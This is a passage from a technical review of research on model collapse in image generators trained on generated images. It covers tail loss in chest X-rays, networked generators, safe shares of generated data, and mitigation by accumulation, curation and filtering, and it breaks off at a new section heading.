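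Vats and colleagues also study where such a loop ends up. A standard diffusion sampler adds random noise, so every possible picture has at least a tiny chance of appearing. They prove that a process of this kind converges to a single final distribution regardless of its starting point. They compare it to Alvin Lucier's 1969 piece *I Am Sitting in a Room*, in which Lucier repeatedly played back and re-recorded a spoken passage until mostly the resonant tones of the room remained. The end state of a loop would likewise depend on the network and its training procedure, not on the original photographs.

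The proof covers a variant in which the model is never retrained and only receives features of its own earlier images as prompts. The team argues that the result also holds for retrained models. The drift curves are mostly consistent with this, although the loop without labels had not settled after 100 rounds.

They warn that models trained on mostly generated data will lose rare concepts, but their experiments did not test this. Both datasets had classes of roughly equal size, and the training loops with labels generated a fixed number of images per class. The participation ratio would miss the loss of a rare subject for the same reason that FID does.

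### Rare findings in chest X-rays

Alemohammad and colleagues saw tails disappear only in artificial data. They repeatedly refitted a mixture of 25 clusters to its own samples, and it gradually lost clusters over 2,000 rounds. They also trained a normalizing flow, a generator that transforms a simple random distribution to match the data, on 10,000 points from a curved distribution with long tails. The tails had gone after 16 rounds, and a bias towards typical samples made this tail loss worse.

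He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, looked for tail loss in medical images. They trained a diffusion model on 5,534 real chest X-rays, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, then trained four more models in turn, each on 5,534 images generated by the previous model. The models took no prompts, so guidance did not affect the results. FID against the real X-rays rose from 22.9 for the first set of generated images to 51.3, 78.8 and 115.9 for the next three.

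To see which medical findings survived, the team used a classifier trained on real X-rays to estimate the probability of each of 11 findings in every generated image. The three most common findings held fairly steady: an enlarged heart (64.8% of images at the start), fluid around the lungs (58.0%) and partial lung collapse (54.3%). Less common ones faded. Pneumonia and consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung) had declined markedly by the last round, and lung opacity, a hazy patch, became increasingly rare. Fluid around the lungs did not vanish from the images, although the abstract lists it among the findings that do. Models did almost stop detecting it in the study's separate experiments on written X-ray reports.

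The less common findings disappeared first, as tail loss predicts. However, the images were also getting much worse, and a classifier may stop recognising pneumonia in a degraded image however often the model draws it. An enlarged heart is a big shape that can survive blurring, while pneumonia often appears as a faint, patchy texture. The findings that faded may therefore have been the most visually subtle ones, whatever their frequency. He and colleagues suggest that rare findings disappear because they require precise anatomical detail. A useful control would be to degrade real X-rays to the same extent and see whether the classifier stops finding pneumonia in those too. A radiologist could also have checked the images, but the physicians in the study reviewed only written discharge summaries.

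Men made up 53% of the patients in the real X-rays and 70% of the apparent patients in the last generated set, and ages clustered more closely around 60. Chance cannot explain the shift in sex, because with 5,534 images, random sampling moves a share of 53% by about 0.7 percentage points per round, or 1.3 points over four rounds, and the observed shift was more than 16 points. Enlarging the set did not reduce the shift in a smaller version of the loop, where men made up 74.2% of the final images whether the set stayed at 500 images per round or grew to 2,500.

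The cause could be a systematic error in the generator or an error in the measurement. Generated X-rays have no real patients, and He and colleagues do not explain how they assigned an age and sex to each image. If they used another classifier, poor images would push its predictions towards the average patient, which would narrow the ages even if the generator had kept its full variety. When three-quarters of every training set was real, the ages in the last round were still 7.6 years away from the real distribution, compared with 10.3 years in the loop without real images. That much real data should have diluted nearly all the errors from earlier rounds, so most of the gap probably arose within a single round or from how the ages were estimated.

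The team also trained one diagnostic classifier on 5,000 real X-rays and another on 5,000 generated ones, then tested both on 500 real X-rays. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with a given finding above a random image without it. The classifier trained on generated X-rays had a lower AUROC for most findings, with the largest drops for lung lesions (0.13), fluid around the lungs (0.08) and fractures (0.08).

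Some of these drops are more reliable than others. If 3% of the test images showed a fracture, the fracture score would be based on 15 cases, and its margin of random error would be about as large as the drop. Fluid around the lungs is common enough in these X-rays that its drop is probably real, but it is not a rare finding, and its share in the generated images had held steady. It is also unclear from the study how the generated images got their diagnostic labels. The generator took no prompts, so the labels could not have come from them, and wrong labels would also lower the scores.

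In a second comparison, the team added 4,000 generated images to 1,000 real ones. Results improved slightly for some findings and got worse for others, with no clear pattern. This suggests that the generated X-rays contained little useful information that the real ones lacked, but it does not show that the generated ones contained fewer rare findings.

The study estimated the spread in FID by resampling images from a run, not by repeating the whole loop of training and generation. The results are consistent with a diffusion model losing the tails of its distribution, but they do not distinguish this from general degradation.

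### Models that train on one another's images

Real training sets contain images from many generators, not only from the one that the developer is replacing. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studied this case with four pretrained models, two based on diffusion and two on flow matching. In each round, every model generated 10,000 images and then fine-tuned on a mixture of 10,000 real and generated images. The study linked the models in different patterns, which determined whose images each model received. When all four could use the full CIFAR-10 set, FID rose with the share of generated images under every pattern.

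They then gave the models different real images. One had all ten CIFAR-10 classes, another had cats and deer, a third had dogs and frogs, and the fourth had horses, ships and trucks. The more generated images they exchanged and the more densely they were linked, the more alike their output generally became. Wei and colleagues derive a limit for a simplified case, in which links run equally in both directions and each model's average output matches its training mixture:

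D_out ≤ D_real / (1 + r·μ₂)²

D_real is the variance between the models' real datasets, measured on their average image features, and D_out is the variance between the models' outputs. The ratio of generated to real training images is r, and μ₂ measures how well connected the network is. If four models each take their generated images equally from all four, and half of their training data is generated, r and μ₂ are both 1 and D_out is at most a quarter of D_real. If the models instead form two pairs, and each takes 90% of its generated images from within its own pair, μ₂ falls to 0.2 and D_out can be up to 69% of D_real. Separate communities of models could therefore keep their differences for longer.

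Models can grow more alike without losing rare subjects. A model that began with only cats and deer receives frogs and trucks from the others, so its range may widen even as the group becomes more uniform, but deer make up a smaller share of its training images. The measure compares each model's average image, so it cannot show how these two effects balance out, and CIFAR-10 has no rare classes to lose. Instability can also raise the measure, because models that degrade in different ways look more different from one another, as happened when each model trained only on its own output.

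The effect of the pattern itself is still unclear. Shorter cycles of links seemed to reduce the damage on CIFAR-10 but sometimes made the loop less stable in the team's tests on artificial clusters.

### Are these loops realistic?

Critics object that nobody builds an image generator this way. Developers use far more data and keep adding new photographs, and people choose which generated images to publish. He and colleagues partly agree, acknowledging that contamination in real medical records may happen more gradually. The table shows how much each experiment differed from commercial practice.

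| Study | Generator | Training images per round | Real images after the first round | What it measured beyond average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alemohammad and colleagues | Digit model, retrained from scratch | 60,000 in the loop without real data | None, the original set or new ones | Recall |
| *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* | Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned | 391 to 1,008 | None in the main loop | Recall |
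| He and colleagues | X-ray model | 5,534 | None in the main loop | Classifier readings of 11 findings, age and sex |
| Vats and colleagues | Digit and photo models, retrained from scratch | 50,000 | None | Spread of image features |
| Wei and colleagues | Four pretrained models, fine-tuned | 10,000 per model | CIFAR-10 images, in varying amounts | Differences between models |

The hardest objection to answer is that these experiments were small. None of these teams retrained a text-to-image model from scratch, and the loops that did start from scratch used tiny pictures of a few kinds of object. The fine-tuning team also tried a larger model, Stable Diffusion XL, and its images degraded too, but the team reused the older model's settings, which it says may not have suited the larger one. In some loops, a larger starting collection delays the damage, but no experiment has measured how much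 it would do so with hundreds of millions of images.

New real images clearly helped in the digit loop, but reusing old ones is less effective. In the fine-tuning experiments, images still degraded at γ = 7.5 when the training set kept the original pictures and all the generated ones. Even when the originals replaced 90% of the generated images in every round, FID roughly doubled over six rounds. These experiments used about a thousand pictures, so they are weak evidence about a web-scale collection that keeps growing.

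No person chose the images in any of these five studies' loops, but guidance acted as a form of selection because it favours images that fit the prompt well. Alemohammad and colleagues treat guidance as equivalent to a person picking out the best pictures, and call both "sampling bias". If that is right, selection would make the loops more realistic but also reduce variety, since guidance preserved quality and reduced recall. The comparison is only partly convincing, because people also pick images for being unusual. Shi and colleagues showed that a developer who filters for variety can slow the damage.

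Loops of 50 or 100 rounds are hard to defend as forecasts, since a developer might release only a few major models in several years. Failures within the first few rounds matter more. Fine-tuned Stable Diffusion deteriorated by the third round, and the FID of the X-rays more than doubled between the first and second sets of generated images.

The fine-tuning experiments are also the closest to real practice. Hobbyists collect pictures in a particular style from the web, fine-tune a public model on them, and share both the model and its images on sites such as CivitAI. The next person who collects pictures in that style will probably pick up some of those images, in a collection that may have only a few hundred pictures.

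Rare subjects in very large collections may be vulnerable in a similar way. A web-scale dataset might hold billions of pictures but only a hundred of a particular village church, and by the histogram result, that hundred would determine how soon the church disappears from generated images. None of these studies tracked named rare subjects through several rounds of training on a large collection, which would test whether the result carries over to image generators.

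## How large must the share of generated images be before it does harm?

There is no single share at which generated images begin to do harm. Experiments have found distorted output when 3% of the training set was generated, and no measurable damage at 75%. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the number of rounds, the size of the training set, the model that made the images and the measure of harm. For a rare subject, the harm should grow smoothly with the share, at a rate that depends on how faithfully the generator reproduces that subject, but none of these experiments measured this.

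Four research teams directly varied the share of generated images. Bohacek and Farid (2023), in *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, repeatedly fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 900 pictures of faces. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, retrained smaller models on mixtures of real images and the models' own output. Hataya, Bao and Arai (2022), in *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?*, and Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, trained each model only once, on pictures from a different generator.

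| Study | Generated share | Rounds | Source of the generated images | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohacek and Farid | 3.3% to 100% of 900 faces | 5 | The model itself | FID, match to the prompt | Distorted faces at every share |
| Bertrand and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Up to 50%, and 100% | Repeated | The model itself | FID, precision, recall | Stable up to 50%, diverged at 100% |
| Bertrand and colleagues, small face photographs | Up to 50%, and 100% | Repeated | The model itself | FID, precision, recall | Stable below about a third |
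| Hataya and colleagues | 20% to 100% of ImageNet | 1 | Stable Diffusion | FID, precision, recall | FID best at 40%, recall lower at every step |
| Aubin and colleagues | 10% to 100%, mixed with ImageNet | 1 | FLUX.2-klein-4B | FID, pairwise diversity | No clear harm up to 75%, much worse at 100% |

### One round of training

Hataya and colleagues used ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. They generated 1,400 images per category with Stable Diffusion, using prompts such as "A photo of African elephant". They then replaced 20%, 40%, 80% or all of the photographs with generated images, shrank everything to 64 by 64 pixels and trained a new diffusion model on each resulting dataset.

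| Generated share | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.9 | 0.665 | 0.644 |
| 20% | 12.6 | 0.699 | 0.621 |
| 40% | 11.0 | 0.730 | 0.585 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 0.795 | 0.490 |
| 100% | 16.9 | 0.831 | 0.364 |

FID was best when 40% of the images were generated, and even at 80% it was better than with real photographs alone. But recall fell with each increase in the generated share, so a developer who chose the mixture by FID would lose 9% of the recall. The largest drop came from replacing the final fifth of the real photographs, which lowered recall by 0.126, compared with 0.023 for the first fifth.

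The Stable Diffusion images were less varied than real photographs. Their recall against ImageNet's validation photographs was 0.344, compared with 0.791 for the real training photographs. Using between 200 and 1,300 prompt variations for each category, such as requests for monochrome pictures or outdoor settings, raised recall only to 0.450, so the short prompts did not cause most of the missing variety.

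Some categories fared much worse than the average. ImageNet has a category for the titi, a South American monkey, but "titi" is also a name for people, plants and places, so Stable Diffusion's images for that prompt were a jumble. An image classifier trained only on generated images kept getting such categories wrong. For these categories, a generated image adds almost nothing to the training set, however good the generator is on average.

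The same share of generated images can help train one model and harm another. With 20% generated images, the image generator's FID improved, but a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%. The classifier's accuracy fell to 65.3% with 80% generated images and to 15.7% with 100%. To check how much of this drop came merely from using images unlike the test set, Hataya and colleagues replaced the generated images with real photographs from WebVision, which was collected by searching the web for the category names. Accuracy was 68.3% with 80% WebVision photographs and 61.3% with 100%. The real photographs therefore reproduced most of the drop at 80%, but only about a quarter of the drop at 100%.

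Aubin and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 with a much better generator, FLUX.2-klein-4B. They trained six text-to-image models on mixtures of its output and ImageNet photographs to decide whether generated images belonged in MONET, an open training set of 103.8 million captioned images filtered from 2.9 billion. About 13% of MONET's images come from three openly licensed generators (Z-Image, FLUX.1-schnell and FLUX.2-klein-4B), and every image is tagged with its source.

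After 400,000 training steps, FID (lower is better) was 8.1 with no generated images, 8.3 at a 10% share, 8.0 at 25%, 7.6 at 50%, 7.2 at 75% and 15.0 at 100%. Diversity stayed between 0.59 and 0.60 up to a share of 75%, then dropped to 0.47 at 100%. The generated images also improved the match between pictures and prompts. Neither this test nor the earlier one showed the loss of quality that some developers report from small shares.

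Three features of the design limit what the result shows about rare subjects. The test covered one round, so no model trained on its own mistakes. The generated pictures came from a stronger model, which had learned from far more than ImageNet and could add things that the photographs lacked. The diversity score compares ten pictures made from the same prompt, averaged over 2,000 prompts, so like other pairwise scores it can miss the loss of a rare subject such as otterhounds. If FLUX never drew a subject, a mixture with 75% generated images would contain that subject at a quarter of its original frequency, and if the subject was rare, neither score would change noticeably.

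A diversity score of 0.59 with 75% generated images is therefore compatible with the falling recall in the older experiment. The newer generator may produce more varied images, or the newer test may have measured a kind of variety that survives longer. Telling which would require computing recall for the 2026 models.

The team also trained a model with about 4 billion parameters on the whole of MONET. It scored 0.74 on GenEval, a benchmark of how well images follow prompts, slightly above two models of comparable size, SANA-1.5 (0.72) and Lumina-Image 2.0 (0.73). A model can therefore be competitive when 13% of its training images are generated. But the team did not train the same model without the generated images, so their effect at that scale remains unknown.

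### Repeated rounds

The lowest harmful share in these experiments, 3.3%, comes from Bohacek and Farid. They chose 900 photographs from FFHQ, a set of 70,000 faces, taking 30 from each of 30 groups defined by age, race and gender. They then used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to make a counterpart to each photograph. They fine-tuned the model's denoising network on a mixture of real and generated faces, used the result to generate 900 new faces, and repeated the cycle five times. At 3.3%, one of the 30 faces in each group was generated.

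Quality improved slightly in the first round. By the fifth round, the faces were badly distorted at every share of generated images from 3.3% to 100%, while a model fine-tuned five times on real photographs alone did not degrade. At shares above 10%, the faces in later rounds also looked very alike. The damage spread beyond faces. After fine-tuning with 25% generated portraits, the model often put the same blotchy textures into a picture of a dog walker in a field of sunflowers.

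Neither exaggerated colours nor malformed faces explained the collapse. Generated faces had stronger contrast and colour than real ones, so in one run the researchers matched their colours to real photographs in every round. In another, they replaced the visibly malformed faces. Both runs used only generated faces, and both collapsed as fast as the other runs.

Five more rounds of training on real photographs only partly repaired the 25% model. Its FID returned to the level of the original model, but some faces stayed distorted. The average match between image and prompt was 27.3, compared with 35.1 for the original, and the match varied more from face to face.

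Bertrand and colleagues found much higher tolerance in a seemingly similar loop. They too kept fine-tuning one network, and they mixed its latest output with real images in every round. On CIFAR-10, their diffusion model stayed stable even with as many generated images as real ones. On faces shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, it was stable when there were fewer than half as many generated images as real ones, a generated share below one third. At equal numbers, FID could drift upwards, although sample faces still looked about as good as those from a model retrained only on photographs.

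They also proved a condition under which such a loop is stable:

λ · (1 + Lε/k) < ½

Here λ is the number of generated images per real image, so the generated share is λ/(1 + λ), and ε is the distance between real images and the best approximation that the network can represent. The constant k is how sharply the training objective peaks at that approximation, and L is how much the objective's curvature near it changes from one image to another.

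If the network can represent real images perfectly, ε is zero and the condition allows any λ below ½, again a generated share below one third. The limit is lower for a worse network. But the proof also assumes that Lε is smaller than k, which keeps the bracket below 2, so every λ up to ¼ qualifies. A generated share of up to 20% is therefore safe wherever the assumptions hold. With a perfect network, each round multiplies any deviation from the best model by λ/(1 − λ), which is one third at a 20% share.

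The theorem guarantees stability near a good starting point, but it doesn't set a limit beyond which loops fail. The CIFAR-10 model was stable well outside the conditions the guarantee covers. "Stable" means that the network returns to the best model it could have learned from real images alone, so a rare subject that this model already lacked would remain missing. The theorem also assumes unlimited samples. A second result allows for finite samples and shows that the network stays within some distance of the best model.

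The two loops used different amounts of data. Bertrand and colleagues had 50,000 or 70,000 real images and showed the network at least a million pictures per round, while Bohacek and Farid had 900 and showed it 45,000. Bohacek and Farid also used text prompts and left most sampling settings at their defaults, which in Stable Diffusion normally include strong guidance. The diffusion models in Bertrand and colleagues' loops sampled without prompts. The fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 also degraded under strong guidance when 10% of its training pictures were generated. Two separate experiments have therefore found harm from a generated share of 10% or less when Stable Diffusion is fine-tuned on about a thousand pictures.

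Neither data size nor guidance explains why shares of 3.3% and 100% both led to collapse by the fifth round. By the law for accumulating errors, a model trained on 3.3% generated images should inherit only about 0.1% of the previous model's drift. That law is for models fitted afresh in each round, whereas here the same network was trained further each time, so its mistakes could build up. But continued training did not harm the network that saw only photographs. Bohacek and Farid list the cause among their open questions, and the result would be more convincing if another group repeated it.

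Recall, a measure of diversity, rose at every share of generated images in the diffusion models of Bertrand and colleagues, but fell in the experiments of Hataya and colleagues. Guidance is the likely reason for the difference, because an unguided sampler does not favour typical images. The higher recall need not mean that the models generated more rare subjects, though. Recall is computed from spheres around the generated images, which grow when the images scatter. The images probably did scatter, since precision fell over the rounds of retraining.

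### What the proof of harm at 1% assumes

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proves that even a tiny fixed share of generated data, such as 1%, can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The proof concerns regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from a list of d features. In the real data, this number is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise of variance σ². In the generated data, the weights are slightly wrong.

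The model cannot tell which examples are generated, so with a generated share s it learns a compromise. Call the correct weights w and the generator's weights w + δ. With plenty of data, the learned weights approach

(1 − s)·w + s·(w + δ) = w + s·δ

The model inherits a fraction s of the generator's mistake, and its squared error therefore contains s². With n training examples, the total error on real data is approximately

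σ²·d/n + s²·c²

where c² is the average squared gap between the generator's answers and the true ones, before noise. More data shrinks the first term and leaves the second alone.

This form of collapse can be mild. Suppose the gap is as large as the noise (c² = σ² = 1), which Dohmatob and colleagues class as very low quality. A generated share of 1% then adds 0.0001 to the error. The ordinary error falls to that level only at 10,000 examples per feature, so with fewer examples the contamination has little effect. A 10% share adds 0.01, which the ordinary error reaches at 100 examples per feature. They count this as collapse because extra data eventually stops helping, which is a much milder problem than distorted faces.

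The theorem does not cover tail loss. It assumes that real and generated examples have the same features in the same proportions and differ only in their answers, so rare cases cannot go missing. It also covers only one round of training and holds the quality gap fixed while the dataset grows without limit. The floor would fall if the generator improved as the dataset grew.

The team proved a similar result for a simplified neural network, in which larger models generally suffer more from poor generated data, though past a certain size the trend can reverse. In experiments, they trained small networks on handwritten digits and GPT-2, an early language model, on simple children's stories. Moderate shares of well-written generated stories slowed GPT-2's improvement. The researchers expect that the improvement would eventually level off, but they did not observe this.

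*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a later study of language models, disputes how far such results carry over. It tested a single round of training and found that generated text could help when it rephrased natural text and was mixed with natural text. Textbook-style text written by a model often lowered performance, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text. In the regression formula, the two kinds of generated text differ in c², which a rule based on s alone would ignore.

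Neither the proof nor its experiments cover diffusion models. But diffusion training does minimise a squared error, and the drift in a diffusion loop likewise carries over in proportion to s², so a similar floor is plausible for image generators. Its height would depend on the quality gap, which nobody knows for a commercial model.

### How much of a rare subject survives

A simple model shows how the share, the number of rounds and the quality of the generator combine for one rare subject. Suppose the subject makes up a fraction p of real images, and each model draws it at r times the frequency in its own training set. With r = 0.8, a fifth of the otterhounds disappear at each pass through a model. Let real images make up a fraction a of every training set. If the subject's frequency in one training set is x, its frequency in the next is

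a·p + (1 − a)·r·x

The frequency stops changing when both sides of this update are equal, at

x = a·p / (1 − (1 − a)·r)

With r = 0.8, the subject keeps the following percentages of its original frequency.

| Real share | Training set after one update | After three updates | In the long run | Model's output in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 78% |
| 50% | 90% | 84% | 83% | 67% |
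| 10% | 82% | 60% | 36% | 29% |

The output column is lower because the model underrepresents the subject again when it generates images. Even a model trained only on real images would show the subject at 80% of its true frequency, so only the drop below 80% is harm from the loop. When half the training images are real, that drop is modest and nearly complete after three updates, but when only 10% are real, it continues for about ten.

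The formula has no threshold, because each additional generated image lowers a subject's frequency in the training set a little. A developer can still choose one by deciding how much loss to accept. If a subject may lose a tenth of its frequency, the generated share can reach 18% when r is 0.5, 36% when r is 0.8 and 69% when r is 0.95. At a share of 5%, the figure associated with Adobe's Firefly generator, a subject with r = 0.8 would keep 99% of its frequency, and one that the generators never drew would keep 95%.

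Khelifa and colleagues derived a formula for how fine structure fades under leftover noise. It has the same form as the output column, with r = e^(−n·t₀/2). They also showed that if the network repeats the same error in every round, each component of the error grows to at most 1/a times its one-round size, where a is the share of real images. This limit is 1.1 times with 90% real images, 2 times with 50% and 10 times with 10%. In their eight-round loops on CIFAR-10, with real shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the loss of fine detail grew fastest at the low real shares.

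Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, asked how much human data would guarantee that a whole distribution stays close to its proper shape. Their model is a list of n possible outputs with a probability for each, and they have language models in mind. The dataset grows at every step by some generated items, sampled at temperature T, and by μ times as many human ones. Earlier work on the same equations had measured closeness by ordinary straight-line distance. That distance misleads when n is large: two distributions that share no outputs at all can lie almost on top of each other, because each probability is tiny. The new proof uses the Fisher-Rao distance,

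arccos( Σ √(θᵢ·φᵢ) )

where θᵢ and φᵢ are the probabilities of item i in the two distributions. Two distributions with nothing in common are always π/2 apart, however long the list.

By this stricter measure, the human data needed for the guarantee rises steeply as the rarest item gets rarer. In the simplest case, with T = 1 and a network that learns its data perfectly, the proof requires slightly more than 2/δ² human items per generated item, where δ is the frequency of the rarest item. That ratio is about 200 to 1 if the rarest item makes up a tenth of the data, and about 200 million to 1 for otterhounds, at one in 10,000.

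The bound behind these figures is sufficient but, in that same simplest case, far from necessary. There, the equations of Marchi and colleagues bring the distribution back to the human one for any positive amount of human data, because a perfect copier at T = 1 introduces no error to correct. The paper has no experiments showing where a real model would fall between these two extremes.

One intermediate step of the proof is more informative about rare items. It guarantees a minimum frequency for the rarest item only if μδ is larger than the network's error on any single item's probability. With equal amounts of human and generated data, that error must be smaller than the rarest item's frequency. For otterhounds, an error of 0.0001 would void the guarantee.

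At temperatures below 1, which favour likely outputs, r is not really constant and falls as a variant becomes rarer. For example, if a prompt has two variants, each round sharpens their probabilities by the power 1.5, and half of the data stays real, a variant that starts at 10% settles at 5.7% of the training set and 1.5% of the output. Its r falls from 0.36 to about 0.26. A variant that starts at 1% settles at 0.52% of the training set but only 0.04% of the output, with r near 0.07. Real images keep a variant's share of the training set from falling below a·p, but they do much less to maintain its share of the output.

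A single r also cannot capture differences between subjects. FLUX might draw Labradors too often and titis hardly at all, and the mix of generators and prompts behind the pictures on the web would give each subject its own r. People who like otterhounds could even push r above 1 for that breed by posting pictures of it. A generic shaggy dog captioned "otterhound" counts toward r the same as a correct otterhound, so a count of labels would miss the second kind of damage. Because r is an average, it also leaves out losses by chance.

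The formula may also overstate compounding, because it assumes a new loss in every round. In the idealised loop of Bertrand and colleagues, the best model that the network can represent comes out unchanged after training on a mixture of real images and its own output. If it drew otterhounds a fifth too rarely after training on photographs, the shortfall would stay at a fifth in later rounds, whatever the share of generated images. The formula's assumption suits guided sampling better than a perfect fit.

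Measuring r for a rare subject takes a very large sample. Among a million generated images, a model with r = 0.8 would produce about 80 otterhounds instead of 100, a gap only slightly larger than two standard deviations of chance variation.

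## Can generated images be kept in training without losing rare cases?

Generated images can stay in a training set without the average error growing indefinitely, and some methods use them to improve a model. It is less clear whether rare subjects survive, because no experiment has tracked them directly. In one training loop that kept every real photograph, the generated faces still lost their glasses and accessories. The most encouraging result comes from a correction method that raised recall, but its developers tested only one round of correction.

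### Accumulating old and new data

The case for keeping generated images in training starts with adding them to earlier data instead of replacing that data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer et al., 2024) compared the two approaches for three kinds of model. With small language models, error rose over the rounds when generated data replaced earlier data, but stayed level or fell when it was added.

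Their only diffusion model, GeoDiff, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules. They trained it on 40,000 shapes and ran eight rounds. When generated shapes replaced the earlier training data, the error jumped in the first round that used them and then changed little, but it stayed roughly constant when generated shapes were added to the earlier data.

The image experiments used variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator, and a set of 200,000 celebrity photographs. With replacement, every output eventually showed much the same face. Accumulation worked far better, but the error still rose slowly. The faces continued to vary in major ways, such as gender, but rarer features such as glasses and accessories disappeared, even though every real photograph stayed in the training data.

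Their proof that the error stays bounded concerns linear regression with d features. In each round, the latest model produces new answers for the same T inputs, with random noise of variance σ² added, and these join the pool. The new batch makes up only 1/n of the pool in round n, so the model's weights change by

wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

where eₙ is the error caused by that round's noise. Squaring and averaging gives

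error after n rounds = σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64), so the error is at most about 64% higher than the first model's. If new data replaces the old instead, the sum is n and the error grows without limit.

Rare cases cannot drop out in this setup, because every round reuses the same inputs. The proof also requires random errors that average out to zero. If every model had the same error δ, the first equation would add δ/2, then δ/3, then δ/4. The total would reach 1.9δ by the tenth model and 4.2δ by the hundredth, and would keep growing without limit. Guidance causes this kind of repeated error because it favours the same images every time.

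Adding generated images to the original photographs, rather than replacing them, slows the loss of a rare subject but doesn't stop it. Suppose that each model draws otterhounds at 0.8 times their frequency in its training set, that every round adds as many generated images as there were photographs at the start, and that no new photographs arrive. Otterhounds would keep 90% of their original share in the second training set, 67% in the tenth and 43% in the hundredth, and the share would keep falling toward zero. If each round's generated images replaced the previous training set instead, the share would be down to 13% by the tenth. The average error would hardly change as otterhounds became rarer.

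Accumulation also makes each training set larger than the last, so each model takes more computation to train than the one before. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, kept the amount of computation fixed by training each model on a random sample of the growing pool. In five settings, none of which used images, the error was higher than with full accumulation but lower than with replacement, and it usually levelled off.

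Sampling matters more for a rare subject. If the dog collection started with a million photographs, the tenth pool would hold 10 million images, including all 100 original photographs of otterhounds. A random million from that pool would contain about 67 otterhounds, and only about ten of those would be photographs.

Kazdan and colleagues also found that a little generated data reduced the error when real data was scarce, but any amount of generated data increased it when real data was plentiful. The MONET test does not contradict this, because its generated images came from a stronger model.

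### Selecting the images that people prefer

People publish only some of the images they generate. Midjourney, for example, offers four versions of each picture, the user enlarges a favourite, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects only the enlarged ones. This selection may keep bad images out of a training set, but Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) showed in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that it also makes the set less varied.

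In one mathematical model, a user sees K generated images and picks image x with probability proportional to e^v(x), where v(x) scores how much people like it. The next model trains only on the picked images. The average of e^v provably rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^v. It stops rising only when the scores no longer vary, so in the long run only the best-liked images remain.

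A slight dislike is enough to remove a rare subject. Suppose that people who compare an otterhound with a Labrador choose the otterhound 45% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.2. With four images to choose from, and hardly ever more than one otterhound among them, each round multiplies the breed's share by

4e^(−0.2) / (e^(−0.2) + 3) ≈ 0.86

After ten rounds, rare cases have 22% of their original share left, even if the generator copies frequencies perfectly. If real photographs make up half of every training set, the share of rare cases in the training set levels off at 88% of the original.

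Ferbach and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a flow-matching model and a classifier in place of human judges. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500 based on the classifier's score. When the score was the probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model soon produced almost nothing else. In a second run, the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. The class shares still drifted apart, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Mixing in two real images for every selected one kept the classes roughly even, and the average score still improved.

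Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, added the possibility that people come to like what they are shown. With a simulated user who initially preferred aeroplanes, and no real images, the aeroplane share rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. With 90% real images, it stayed close to 10%. They also proved that enough real data leads every starting point to the same outcome, but at the strength of preference used in the experiment, the proof covers only generated shares below about one in ten billion. The stability with 90% real images is therefore an experimental finding.

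The most useful test compared ways of choosing which real images to add. The goal was to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% or more of the output while the simulated user favoured aeroplanes. An even mix of real images left all four classes below 8%, even though it made up half of each training set. A mix weighted towards the four classes met the target with only a third real images. It cost slightly more because the experiment assigned higher prices to images of rarer classes.

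A developer who knows which subjects are at risk can therefore protect them with fewer real images, but the method does not protect other subjects. With four subjects to protect, the cheapest mix needs real images of at most five classes, so half of CIFAR-10's ten classes may get none.

### Filtering by a classifier's confidence

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*, a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, looked for signs of damage inside the network. As a diffusion model removes noise, its narrowest layer holds a compact description of the image. When the team passed generated images through a model trained only on real ones, these descriptions became more muddled with each round, and different classes overlapped more. Their filter uses this as follows:

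1. Train a diffusion model on real images.
2. Pass the real images through it and record the numbers in its narrowest layer.
3. Train a simple classifier to predict each image's class from those numbers. Where images have no labels, a clustering program can supply groups.
4. In each round, generate new images and add them to the pool of all earlier ones, real and generated.
5. Score every image in the pool by the probability that the classifier gives to its labelled class.
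6. Keep the highest-scoring images, up to a fixed number, and train the next model on them.

The team fine-tuned models for five rounds, with 1,000 images per round, on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces. On the digits and faces, the filter gave a lower FID than random sampling from the same pool, with similar precision and recall. It also kept more real images than random sampling did, without labels showing which were real. The classifier is tiny, so the filter adds little computation.

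Recall did not fall, but rare cases may still be lost. A high score means an image is easy to recognise as a member of its class, so an otterhound labelled "dog" may score lower than a Labrador. Selecting by confidence also made class shares drift apart in experiments by Ferbach and colleagues, but those runs had no real images to hold the shares steady. The pool here starts with real images, so the effect should be weaker. The selection method of Shi and colleagues has the opposite bias, since it favours images unlike the rest. Neither team counted rare subjects.

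### Using a model's output as a negative example

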